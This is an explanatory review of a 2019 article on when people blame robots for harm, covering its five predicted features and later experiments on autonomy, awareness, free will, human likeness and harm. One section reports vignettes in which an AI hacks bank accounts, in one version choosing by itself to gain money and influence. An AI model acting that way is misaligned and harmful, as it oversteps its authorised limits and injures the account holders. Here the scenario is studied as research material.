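# "Holding Robots Responsible": Bigman and colleagues on when people blame machines

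## What question does the article ask, and what does it start from?

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the woman's family sued the state and the city for negligence. A year later the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published a short article on robots and blame. The journal's publisher, Cell Press, opened its press release with the Tempe death and asked when people will start to hold the car itself responsible, or any other robot that does harm. Neuroscience News ran the release online as *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*.

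*Holding Robots Responsible* (2019) is a four-page article in moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgments. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, psychologists at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, wrote it with Ron Alterovitz, a roboticist in the computer science department there, and Adam Waytz, a psychologist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. They ran no experiment and collected no data, so the publication record fairly classes the piece as a "short survey". They combined what psychologists already knew about how people judge one another with some findings on how people see machines, and used this to predict how people will judge a robot that hurts someone. Bigman said they did this early because lawmakers were still writing the rules.

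People tend to confuse three questions about a death like the one in Tempe: whether the machine caused the harm, whether it deserves blame, and whether people will blame it, deservedly or not. An accident investigator can usually answer the first. The second belongs to moral philosophy, since moral responsibility means being a fit target of blame or praise, and a falling branch can cause a death without being one. Bigman and colleagues take up the third, which experiments can answer. The press release blurs the line between the second and third somewhat, because its writers also asked whether blaming a robot would be justified, and the headline describes people as assigning blame "incorrectly". The article offers no test for telling correct blame from incorrect, and a reader who is certain that no machine could ever deserve blame can accept every prediction in it.

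### From autonomy to perceived minds

Bigman and colleagues start with how people judge other people, and write that judgments of responsibility depend on autonomy. For example, a child seems to have less autonomy than an adult, so people hold the child less responsible for wrongdoing. They think something similar already shapes public debate about machines. People argue over the ethics of drones and self-driving cars, which can act on their own, but not over the ethics of tractors and blenders, although a tractor can kill someone too.

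Engineers and lay people mean different things by "autonomous." To an engineer, a robot is autonomous if it can operate in a changing real-world environment for long periods without outside human control. That definition doesn't require a mind. Bigman and colleagues suggest that ordinary people are thinking of mental capacities when they call something autonomous. A machine can be autonomous in one sense but not the other. A pump might run unattended for ten years without seeming to have a will of its own, while a talking robot might seem to have one even though a hidden person operates it. Perceived autonomy, meaning how far people believe a machine acts on its own, is what should predict blame. Much of the argument depends on the claim about what lay people mean, but Bigman and colleagues state it cautiously (lay autonomy is "more likely" a matter of mental capacities) and cite no study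 for it at that point.

Bigman and colleagues answer the objection that robots have no minds with what philosophers call the problem of other minds. Nobody can observe another being's thoughts or feelings, so people infer them from context, cues and cultural assumptions. They do this with friends, dogs and machines. Psychologists use the term mind perception for attributing mental abilities to another being, whether or not it has them. People long resisted the idea that animals had minds but now credit them with rich inner lives. By 2019 there was already evidence that people attribute to machines at least some ability to think, plan, remember and control themselves.

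Bigman and colleagues claim more than they need to when they write that autonomy and moral responsibility are "more matters of perception than objective truths". Taken literally, that would also settle the philosopher's question of whether a robot really is responsible, since it would become responsible as soon as enough people thought it was. The paper's predictions depend only on the weaker claim that people blame a robot according to the mind they think it has.

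People perceive mind along two dimensions, agency and experience. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) describes this division, which Gray and two co-authors proposed in 2007. Agency is the capacity to think, reason, plan and act on intentions. Experience is the capacity to feel emotions and sensations, such as fear and pain. People attribute some agency to machines but almost no experience. *Holding Robots Responsible* (2019) does not use these two terms but illustrates the distinction with an example: the ability to plan ahead matters more to judgments of autonomy and morality than the ability to feel thirsty. The article starts from abilities like planning, adds a machine's appearance and its capacity to do damage, and arrives at five features that should attract blame.

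### Do people want machines to make moral decisions?

The second of the article's two boxes draws on earlier studies by Bigman and Gray of whether people want machines or humans to make life-altering decisions. They ran nine studies with participants from the United States and Canada, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Most of the main comparisons had about 240 participants. Each participant read about a life-altering decision to be made by either a machine or a human, then rated on a five-point scale whether it was appropriate for that party to make the decision, whether that party should be the one to make it, and whether someone should forbid that party from making it. The permissibility score is the average of these ratings.

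| Decision | Outcome in the story | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole for a convicted criminal | Not stated | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky spinal surgery on a child | The child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Missile strike on a suspected terrorist | The target survives, four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| The same spinal surgery | The child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |

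In the last row, the machine chose well and participants still preferred the doctor. This suggests they weren't marking the machine down just because they expected it to choose badly. The stories about the failed surgery and the failed strike were flawed because they described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human as having plenty. Bigman and Gray reran the missile story without those phrases and got nearly the same gap, 1.65 against 2.77.

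Bigman and Gray's explanation is that machines seem to lack a full mind. In the parole study, participants rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while they rated a human committee 3.88 and 3.70. Bigman and Gray then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable, here the ratings of mind. Those ratings accounted for about three fifths of the gap between computer and committee. In the surgery study and the first missile study, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

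This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers measured perceived mind in these studies rather than varying it. When they did vary it, the results were mixed. They gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, which raised its score for experience from 1.14 to 1.95 but left permissibility about the same (2.29 and 2.43). Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unnerves people, and that this cancelled any gain in permissibility. Varying perceived mind had a clearer effect when the decision-maker was human. Participants found it more permissible for a colonel to decide on a missile strike when he was described as having a high capacity for thought rather than a low one (3.27 against 2.71), and his capacity for feeling made a similar difference.

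Greater competence helped the computer only when the difference was obvious. 72 percent of participants picked the computer when told that it succeeded 95 percent of the time and the doctor 75 percent. When other participants rated just one of the two, the computer's better record made no significant difference. In a further study of 100 people, 4 wanted the computer to decide alone, 32 wanted the doctor alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice.

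None of this work measured blame, as Bigman and Gray acknowledged. Disliking a machine's authority is different from holding the machine responsible afterwards. The article links the two judgments through perceived mind. The more mind a machine seems to have, the more acceptable it should be as a decision-maker and the easier it should be to blame. Bigman and colleagues therefore guessed that the aversion might fade as machines came to seem more capable of thought.

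People's aversion to machines making moral decisions had not gone away by 2026, at least among onlookers. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) ran two experiments in China, with 254 and 269 participants, on crashes in which someone had to die. Participants still preferred to have a human driver make the choice rather than an AI. For *‘That’s just weird’* (2025), researchers interviewed experts about self-driving cars, and some gave a reason much like the one in Bigman and Gray's model, that the cars lack "gut feeling, emotion or empathy". Even an advisory role for AI looks less acceptable to people than it did in 2018. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) found across four studies that people were more averse to taking moral advice from an AI than from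 a human. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reviews the literature and also concludes that people seem reluctant to have AI make moral decisions.

The explanation has held up less well than the finding. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants, most of them about a comatose patient on life support. When the doctor switched off life support, participants approved more if the doctor was human than if it was a robot, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale in the first English-language sample. When the doctor kept life support running, they approved equally of the human and the robot. Laakasuo and colleagues argue that if the problem were the robot's lack of a mind, participants would have approved less of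 the robot whatever it decided.

That counts against the mind-perception account, though perhaps not decisively. Laakasuo and colleagues mostly asked whether the decision was right, while Bigman and Gray had asked whether the machine should be deciding at all. Someone could object to a robot's authority and still be relieved that it kept the patient alive. Laakasuo and colleagues themselves treat the two effects as separate. They also call their studies exploratory, since none of their hypotheses held consistently.

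Hüholt and Szech (2026) pose a sharper challenge in *Trusting machines with morality*. Participants chose between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven, and could delegate the choice. In the first study, 17 percent delegated when the delegate was an AI, against 6.75 percent when it was another participant. In larger German and American samples, the corresponding figures were 27.8 and 18.3 percent. So people's aversion to machines making moral decisions can reverse when the choice is their own. However, the human delegate was a fellow participant without the standing of a doctor or a parole board, and more than seven in ten people kept the decision when they could give it to an AI.

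Among people who could delegate to an AI, those facing a real donation rated AI's capacity for feeling slightly higher than those facing a hypothetical one did (1.83 against 1.70). If mind is something people perceive, as the article assumes, they may perceive slightly more of it when doing so is convenient.

### Responsibility and rights

Bigman and colleagues devote one paragraph to whether robots might have moral rights. They mention a 2017 European Union report and the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, both of which favour some protection for robots. They note that part of the debate is about people, since extending moral concern to machines may lead people to treat each other better. The rest is about whether robots have the right sort of mind. Discussions of rights typically focus on the ability to feel, rather than on autonomy, which matters for responsibility.

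The reasoning is clearer if we distinguish a moral agent, who can do right or wrong, from a moral patient, whom others can wrong. People look for an ability to understand and choose an act when they assign blame, and for an ability to suffer when they judge who needs protection. In support of this, Bigman and Gray cite research finding that people who see less capacity for feeling in animals are more likely to eat meat. Later work on AI fits this pattern. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 participants, in which describing an AI as sentient raised moral consideration for it more than describing it as autonomous did.

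The division is less clear-cut than the article implies. In the 2018 studies, people also considered the ability to feel when judging who may make moral decisions, and Bigman and Gray concluded that lay people regard experience as essential to being a moral agent. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a study of perceived mind and morality across many AI systems, also suggests that perceived experience is relatively important in moral attributions to AIs. A robot that seemed able to feel might therefore attract more blame as well as more sympathy.

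Bigman and colleagues take no position on robot rights. They leave open both whether robots will ever feel love or pain and whether people will ever believe that they do.

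## Which five features does the article say make people blame a machine?

Bigman and colleagues predict that people will blame a machine more if it seems to understand what it is doing, acts intentionally, has free will, resembles a human, or can do a lot of damage. The first three are mental abilities, and the more of them people see in a machine, the more autonomous it should seem. The other two, human likeness and the capacity for damage, should increase blame mainly by leading people to think the machine has more of a mind.

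Bigman and colleagues cite two studies of robots for the general link between autonomy and responsibility, but most of their evidence about the individual features comes from research on how people judge other people.

Bigman and colleagues mention medical robots that find and remove tumours, and an example of one makes their predictions easier to compare. Suppose a surgical robot, working alone, cuts into a patient's healthy kidney while removing a tumour, and the patient needs a second operation. In the simplest version, the robot is a steel arm that follows a fixed program. It moves a blade to coordinates that a technician entered, and it can't tell a kidney from a tumour. Most people would probably call this faulty equipment. According to each prediction, people will blame the robot more if one thing about it or the injury is different.

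### Situation awareness

A machine has situation awareness, in the article's sense, if it seems to understand that its action is harmful or involves something morally important. People don't hold a young child responsible for shooting someone if the child doesn't understand that guns are dangerous. Bigman and colleagues think a robot, too, will probably have to seem aware that it is doing harm before people hold it responsible. They word this almost as a requirement but describe the other features as matters of degree.

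Bigman and colleagues thought the robots of 2019 could not appreciate the depth of anyone's suffering but could recognise things that people want to protect. A military drone could tell civilians from soldiers, a self-driving car could pick out pedestrians, and a medical robot could identify healthy organs. They call this "meaning-lite" understanding and say people already attributed some of it to machines.

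If the surgical robot had a camera and software that labeled the kidney as healthy tissue before the blade reached it, people would probably blame it more for the same cut.

The evidence on humans comes from a 2018 experiment. In *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi asked 1,070 people about a train passenger who keeps a seat while someone on crutches has to stand. Participants who read about a passenger who was awake mostly agreed that the passenger deserved blame. Others read that the passenger was asleep, and they mostly disagreed. Both groups tended to think that the passenger ought to give up the seat.

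That experiment tested ignorance of facts, and Kissinger-Knox and colleagues expressly set aside ignorance of right and wrong. Bigman and colleagues require more than factual knowledge, writing that a person must seem aware of "the moral concerns inherent in the situation". Participants presumably took the passenger for an ordinary adult who knew why a person on crutches needs a seat, so the experiment can't show whether people would blame a person or machine that had the facts but no idea why they mattered. It therefore doesn't clearly help Bigman and colleagues' case, even though a robot that labels a kidney as healthy does have the relevant fact.

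People seem to separate these two kinds of understanding. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) ran four studies with about 1,440 American adults. In three, participants rated a beetle, a robot or both on 40 mental capacities. In the fourth, each participant rated one of 21 beings and objects, from a human adult to a stapler. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which ratings rise and fall together, the researchers found three groups of capacities, which they labelled body, heart and mind. The mind group included seeing things and recognising someone. The heart group included telling right from wrong, understanding how others feel, pride and guilt. Someone could therefore easily believe that a robot recognises a kidney without believing that it understands what losing one would mean.

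### Intentionality

People blame others more for intentional harm than for accidental harm. Acting intentionally usually involves wanting something, but Bigman and colleagues doubt that people will see robots as capable of desire. Their definition of intentionality therefore requires only that a robot seem to believe its action will have a certain outcome.

This is a problem for the prediction, because "Holding Robots Responsible" says people blame intentional acts more, "often because people infer a desire or a reason" behind them. If people don't think a robot wants anything, part of that explanation doesn't apply to robots. A reason can also excuse an act. A surgeon who sacrifices a kidney to save the patient's life may deserve thanks, and people might be just as lenient with a robot that made the same choice.

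The robots of 2019 could compare possible actions and pick the one that best served a goal, which fits the thin definition. But Bigman and colleagues predict that blame will increase as robots seem able "to understand and select their own goals", which requires more than the thin definition does. A navigation app, for example, compares routes to a destination that the driver has chosen.

Suppose the surgical robot compares two paths to the tumour. It calculates that the shorter path will damage the kidney, but takes it anyway because that path gives a better chance of removing the whole tumour. People should blame this robot more than one whose blade slipped, and even more if it had decided for itself that removing the whole tumour mattered more than sparing the kidney.

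The article cites Weisman and colleagues for the claim that people see robots as capable of intentionality, and their results partly support it. Working toward a goal was grouped with seeing and remembering, while having desires was grouped with hunger and pain. So people can think of a machine as pursuing a goal without wanting anything. But "having intentions" didn't fit clearly into one group, which suggests that the everyday idea of intention is broader than the article's definition.

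### Free will

Free will means the everyday idea that an agent could have done otherwise. Bigman and colleagues call it central to how ordinary people judge responsibility. They think people don't see robots as having a rich, humanlike free will, but do see them as able to act independently. The robots of 2019 could do so only within narrow limits. Humans had written their programs and could read them, so the robots' behaviour was predictable, and predictability makes an agent seem less free.

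A deep neural network learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and even its makers may struggle to explain what it does. Bigman and colleagues expected that as these networks make machines more opaque, people will find machines harder to predict, see more free will in them, and blame them more.

The surgical robot could run on a neural network trained on thousands of operations instead of a fixed program. If it then cut the kidney and no engineer could explain why, people would probably blame it more than they would blame the robot whose program anyone could check.

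This is probably the least secure of the five predictions, because something can be unpredictable without being free. Nobody can predict a dice roll, but nobody thinks the dice could have chosen differently. A surgical robot that surprises its own engineers might just seem badly made, and people might blame whoever allowed it into an operating theatre. For evidence from humans, Bigman and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Azim Shariff and colleagues, who found that people want less retribution when they take a mechanistic view of human nature. But an opaque neural network is still a mechanism. If people judge an agent less harshly because they think of it as a mechanism, hiding the details may not make much difference.

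Weisman and colleagues add another reason for caution. In their first study, ratings of free will closely followed the body group, with a loading of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match), and barely followed the mind group (0.09). People who attributed free will to something also tended to attribute hunger and pain to it. Part of this may reflect the contrast between a living beetle and a robot, but the loading was still 0.60 when participants judged the wider set of 21. Making choices, however, belonged to the mind group. People may therefore accept that a robot chose to cut the kidney and still deny that it had free will, however opaque its software is.

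The surgical example also shows how hard it is to change just one of these abilities. A robot can't knowingly choose a path through a healthy kidney unless it can recognise the kidney, and if it chose between two paths, it will seem able to have taken the other. The train experiment has the same problem. A sleeping passenger doesn't know about the person on crutches, but also hasn't decided to stay seated and can't stand up. Kissinger-Knox and colleagues considered whether participants were excusing an inability to act, and replied that the passenger couldn't act only because of being asleep. That is true, but it doesn't separate awareness from control. Bigman and colleagues don't say how much each ability should matter, or whether a lot of one can make up for the lack of another.

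### Humanlike appearance

People judge a machine's mind partly by what it can do and partly by how it looks and sounds. Bigman and colleagues predict that humanlike bodies, voices and faces will each lead people to hold a machine more responsible. The published article lists this feature under the heading "Human Likeness". The submitted manuscript used "Anthropomorphism", psychologists' term for the tendency to see a human mind in something that isn't human. The new heading is slightly better because it names a property of the machine rather than something observers do.

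If the surgical robot's original program ran in a machine with a head, two arms and a calm voice that greeted the patient, people would probably blame it more than the steel arm, even though it chose its movements in the same way and made the same cut.

The claim is that a robot's appearance leads people to perceive a mind in it, and that perceiving a mind leads them to blame it. The first step has good support. For example, *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people were far more likely to see a realistic humanoid robot as capable of independent action and emotion if it had eyes. However, a robot doesn't need a human form to be blamed. Of the AI systems rated in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, a Tesla self-driving car scored highest for moral agency, and it was rated about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

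It is less certain that people blame humanlike machines more. Bigman and colleagues write that people "consistently perceive more mind, and therefore more moral responsibility" in such machines. They cite only one source for this, a 2014 experiment that Waytz, Heafner and Epley described in *The Mind in the Machine*. Adam Waytz co-wrote both papers. But the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the experiment, *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*, reports that people in the humanlike car blamed it less for an accident.

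Waytz and colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the normal condition, participants drove the car themselves. In the agentic condition, the car could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features. In the anthropomorphic condition, the car had the same abilities but also a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that explained the features instead of the experimenter.

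After one course, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit their car. The researchers designed this crash to be unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault.

| Condition | Perceived mind (0 to 10) | Overall trust | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.63 | −0.52 | −0.60 |
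| Agentic | 5.86 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Anthropomorphic | 7.30 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The trust and blame scores are standardised, so zero is roughly the average across all participants. Blame rose sharply when the car could drive itself, which fits the article's general claim about autonomy. Waytz and colleagues gave this rise little emphasis, because people can't hold an object responsible if it has no agency. When the car also had a name, a gender and a voice, participants saw more mind in it and blamed it less. The drop was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.03).

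Waytz and colleagues had predicted the drop, reasoning that a car with more of a mind seems more competent and that people excuse a competent driver when someone else causes the crash. They acknowledged that their set-up could not show what would happen if the participants' own car were at fault.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that humanlike cues lead people to perceive a mind in a machine, but not the claim that they then blame it more. Its result on blame suggests the opposite. This doesn't refute the prediction, because Iris was hit, whereas the surgical robot made the cut. People might blame a machine more for its own mistake if they see it as competent, but less if someone else has damaged it. If a nurse had knocked the surgical robot's arm, people might blame the talking humanoid less than the steel arm. Bigman and colleagues leave out a condition the prediction needs,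 which is that people think the machine itself was at fault.

The study is weak evidence for the claim for two other reasons. Iris had a voice but no face or humanlike body, so the result covers only one of the three cues in the prediction. The blame score also combined six questions, which apparently covered the responsibility and punishment of the car's designers and manufacturer as well as the car. A lower score could mean participants blamed the car less, its makers less, or both.

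### Potential harm

Bigman and colleagues thought that the robots of 2019 had powerful computers but a limited ability to act on the world. As robots get better at walking, shooting, operating and driving, they will be able to hurt people more seriously. When people see damage or pain, they look for an intentional agent to hold responsible. If they can't find a person, they may attribute intentions to a corporation or a god. Bigman and colleagues therefore predict that the more damage a robot causes, the more intentional it will seem and the more people will blame it.

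If the patient dies, people should be more inclined to think that the robot meant to do it, even though the robot, its software and the cut are the same as before. Here the harm leads people to see an intention, whereas in the earlier section on intentionality, seeing an intention led them to blame the robot. If this is right, people's view of a machine's mind depends partly on how badly things turned out, and two identical robots could seem to have different minds because one patient died and the other survived.

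The name of this feature is slightly misleading, because Bigman and colleagues start with the harm a robot could do but base their reasoning on harm it has already done. Greater capacity matters because it makes serious injuries possible. A surgical robot that has never hurt anyone could still kill a patient, but their argument doesn't imply that people will see more mind in it for that reason.

Bigman and colleagues also say that people look for other agents to blame when they can't find a person to hold responsible, but they drop this condition when they state the prediction. After a death in a hospital, people can usually blame the surgeon who approved the operation, the managers who bought the robot or the engineers who built it. The death might lead people to blame these humans more and the robot no more than before. The prediction should work best when no human is an obvious target.

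The evidence is also indirect. The article cites *The myth of harmless wrongs in moral cognition*, a 2014 paper by Kurt Gray and colleagues. They argued that people think of wrongdoing as involving both someone who acts and someone who suffers, and mentally fill in whichever is missing. But their experiments were mainly about people imagining a victim when they see a wrong. To blame a robot for a patient's death, people would have to make the opposite inference, from a victim to a wrongdoer, and then accept a machine in that role.

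## Have experiments borne the predictions out?

Experiments support some of the five predictions much better than others. People blame a machine more when it chooses a harmful method itself or knows the risk. There is little evidence that opaque software makes a machine seem free and therefore blameworthy, and the results on humanlike appearance and harm are mixed. Most of this evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which groups of people read different versions of a short invented case and judge those involved.

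### Independence and intention

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. They varied how much the AI decided for itself, which they call its "agency". "Independence" is less confusing here, because "agency" also names one dimension of perceived mind.

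About 160 people each read one of three versions of a scenario. In the first, a user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, the user only asked it to make money, and the AI chose to hack. In the third, the AI decided by itself that money would increase its influence in society, and hacked to get it. Participants then rated the blame that the AI and the user each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100. In a follow-up study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in the first two versions, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

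| How the hacking came about | Blame for an AI hacker | Blame for a human hacker |
|---|---|---|
| The instructor chose the goal and the method | 47 | 87 |
| The instructor chose the goal and the hacker chose the method | 74 | 94 |
| The hacker chose both | 73 | Not tested |

Blame of the AI rose by 26 points when the AI itself chose the crime, which supports the prediction about intentionality. Bigman and colleagues had also expected blame to increase as machines seemed able to choose their goals, but an AI that chose to seek power got no more blame than one that a user had asked for money. Blame could have gone higher, since human hackers scored as high as 94. Perhaps people think that choosing to rob a bank is bad enough, whatever the money is for.

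The first two versions also differ in what the user does. The user orders a crime in the first but makes an innocent request in the second, and blame of the user fell from 87 to 50. Participants might therefore have blamed the AI more in the second version because no human had done anything wrong. A later study in the series makes this less likely, because participants judged the AI much as before when Carro and Lagnado added a company that had either skipped security tests or ignored their results.

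Another of their studies divided the AI into a language model, which planned the theft, and a separate software tool, which carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the planner 70 points of blame and the tool 79. If blame depended only on who chose the method, the planner should have scored higher. People also seem to care about which part did the damage, although the tool in the story had some independence too.

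### Autonomy or mind?

Bigman and colleagues think independence matters because it makes a machine seem to have more of a mind. Carro and Lagnado didn't measure perceived mind, so they couldn't test this explanation. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, measured autonomy and perceived mind, and found that only autonomy helped explain whom people held responsible.

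In four studies, a total of 1,801 participants each read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't reveal which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100. They gave a human 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human, even when they imagined themselves as the human on the team.

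In the second study, participants also rated which team member had more autonomy, and they saw the AI as having less than a human colleague. That difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI's presence raised the human's share. In the fourth study, participants rated whether the other team member could tell right from wrong, understand others' feelings, remember things and make plans. The AI scored 3.6 out of 7, and human colleagues scored 4.6 to 5.0. But these ratings didn't predict how people divided responsibility once the researchers controlled for whether the colleague was human.

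Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people consider how free an AI is to act within its role, rather than how capable its mind is. If so, Bigman and colleagues were right that perceived autonomy predicts blame but wrong about what ordinary people mean by autonomy. Someone might think an AI is clever and still hold a loan officer responsible, because the officer could have overruled it.

The studies aren't strong enough to settle this. Nyilasy and colleagues never put autonomy and mind into the same analysis, and they measured them differently. Participants used sliders to divide both autonomy and responsibility between the two team members, but rated only one member's mind. That similarity in format is likely to make responsibility correlate more closely with autonomy than with mind. The mind ratings also combined planning with understanding feelings, which could hide an effect of either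 one. The researchers didn't preregister the studies, so they hadn't publicly committed to their methods and analyses in advance. Any responsibility taken from the AI had to go to the human, so the results can't show whether people were excusing the AI or blaming the human.

Some evidence suggests that perceived mind matters too. Carro and Lagnado cite an experiment by Joo (2024) in which perceived mind increased blame of an AI. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reports a survey in which 975 Americans rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things on scales from 0 to 100. The more agency participants saw in an AI, the more they thought it could do right or wrong, though this link was weaker for AI systems than for the other things.

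Participants in the same survey saw little mind in these systems. Average scores for agency ran from 22 for a robot puppy to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, compared with 94 for an adult human. The systems' scores for experience were lower, from 5 to 17. The survey described ChatGPT as a chatbot that answers questions, so participants might rate a version that carries out long tasks alone quite differently.

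### Awareness

The prediction about situation awareness has the most direct support. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about a farm where "Jarvis" uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis knew about the pollution in only some versions. The weather also varied, so either a dry season left many people seriously ill or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody got hurt.

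Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame. Participants blamed Jarvis much more for knowingly taking the risk, whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. They considered the action about equally wrong in all three cases. They blamed the human and the company about equally, and generally blamed the robot somewhat less.

Stuart and Kneer checked whether participants really believed that a robot could know something by offering more cautious descriptions, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not favor these more for the robot than for the human. They may have meant it literally when they said the robot knew, but they had just read in the story that it did, and some may have repeated what they read.

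Like the study of the sleeping train passenger, the experiment varied only knowledge of a fact, so it doesn't show whether people consider a machine's understanding of right and wrong before they blame it.

People may infer an AI's awareness from its choices. Carro and Lagnado asked participants how far the AI could have foreseen the bank losses. The average rating was 52 when the user had told the AI to hack and 69 when it chose to hack, although it did the same thing in both cases. This makes it hard to tell how much of the extra blame came from intention and how much from awareness.

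### Free will and opacity

If opaque software makes a machine seem freer and more blameworthy, explaining how the machine reached its decision should reduce blame. Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues tested such explanations in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), using an app that sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous.

In their first study, 410 people used the app to decide which mushrooms to pick. About half saw only its verdicts. The others also saw which parts of each photograph had influenced the verdict, along with similar examples. All then imagined that the app had wrongly approved a mushroom and a friend had fallen ill after eating it. Participants who had seen explanations blamed the AI less (3.72 compared with 4.15 on a seven-point scale).

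That result fits the prediction, but the first study didn't ask about free will, so it doesn't show that free will was the reason. The explanations might have shown people that they could have caught the mistake themselves, though people who saw explanations didn't blame themselves significantly more. The explanations might also have made the app look like a simple image-matching tool that nobody would think of blaming.

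Mara and colleagues didn't replicate the result in a second study of 501 people. They tested three types of explanation separately, and none significantly changed how much participants blamed the AI. This time they also asked about free will, and most participants denied that the AI had any (the average was 1.80 out of 5). Participants who saw more free will in the AI didn't blame it more; the correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

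However, people who saw more free will in the AI were more likely to say it was responsible for its actions (a correlation of 0.38), and people who said it was responsible tended to blame it more (0.30). So free will and blame could be linked indirectly. Any effect of free will is also hard to detect when almost everyone rates the AI low on it.

Other evidence points against the prediction. Stuart and Kneer describe a study by Shank and DeSanti in which people who received information about an AI's algorithm attributed more mind to the AI and blamed it more. Perhaps learning how a system works sometimes makes it seem more sophisticated rather than more mechanical.

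The role swap in the hacking experiments gives more support to the general idea that free will matters. Participants assigned 87 points of blame to a human who followed an order to hack, and 47 to an AI that did the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that a human can refuse an order, so obeying it implies sharing the intention behind it, whereas people may see an AI as having little choice. This explanation is close to the everyday idea of free will. But they didn't ask participants whether the AI could have refused, and the versions didn't differ in how opaque the AI's software was.

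### Humanlike appearance

In the driving simulator experiment, after another driver hit the car, people blamed the car less if it had a name and a voice. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), looked at robots that face a moral choice of their own. In their scenario, a runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners, and a repair robot can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Some participants read the same text but saw a drawing of either a mechanical or a humanoid robot. Others read about a human repairman or an AI with no robot body.

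In the first experiment, with 633 people, participants who read a neutrally worded version blamed the human more for diverting the train (48 points) than for doing nothing (28). They blamed the mechanical robot less for diverting it (24) than for doing nothing (31). As with the human, they blamed the humanoid robot more for diverting the train, by about 10 points.

The drawing seemed to affect which decision people blamed, but Malle and Scheutz report no general increase in blame for the humanoid, contrary to what Bigman and colleagues predicted. People may judge a robot that looks human by human standards, which can reduce or increase the blame it gets, depending on what it did.

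Even that conclusion is shaky. The difference between the two robots in the first experiment wasn't statistically significant. A second experiment, with 941 people, didn't reproduce the pattern. In a third, with 423 people, the mechanical robot again differed from the human in the expected direction, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). Malle and Scheutz reported the failed experiment in full and called their conclusion tentative.

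Whether a machine has a body may affect blame more than whether that body looks human. Many participants said a machine wasn't a suitable target for blame. In the third experiment, among those who saw pictures, 45 percent said this about the AI without a robot body and 26 percent said it about the robots.

### Harm

Researchers have found some support for the predicted link between harm and perceived intention, but not for the idea that a harmful robot seems to have more of a mind in general.

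*Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) reports three experiments about a robot and an elderly man, each with 112 to 129 participants. The first used written stories in which a care robot either attacked the man or failed to support him when he tripped. The third used short animations in which a robot or a human either kicked the man over or ran to help as he fell. In both, participants saw less agency and consciousness in the attacker. The second experiment used still pictures. Participants saw less capacity for feeling in a robot wielding a club than in one reaching out to help, but the differences in agency and consciousness weren't significant.

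Swiderska and Küster attribute this to dehumanisation, here the tendency to see wrongdoers as less than fully human. Yet participants who saw the pictures or animations also rated the attack as more intentional than the attempt to help (6.30 against 4.52 out of 7 in the animations). They could apparently believe that the robot meant to kick the man while attributing less mind to it overall. The prediction about harm depends only on whether people judge the act intentional, so it fits this result better than the article's broader claim that blame depends on perceived mind.

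In a second paper, *Seeing the mind of robots* (2020), Küster and Swiderska showed 253 people pictures of a robotic or human figure and found that they saw more mind in it if it had a visible burn. The figure in these pictures was the victim, so the result supports the idea that people see a mind in whoever gets hurt. That doesn't imply that they see one in a robot that hurts somebody, so the apparent conflict with the first paper isn't a real one.

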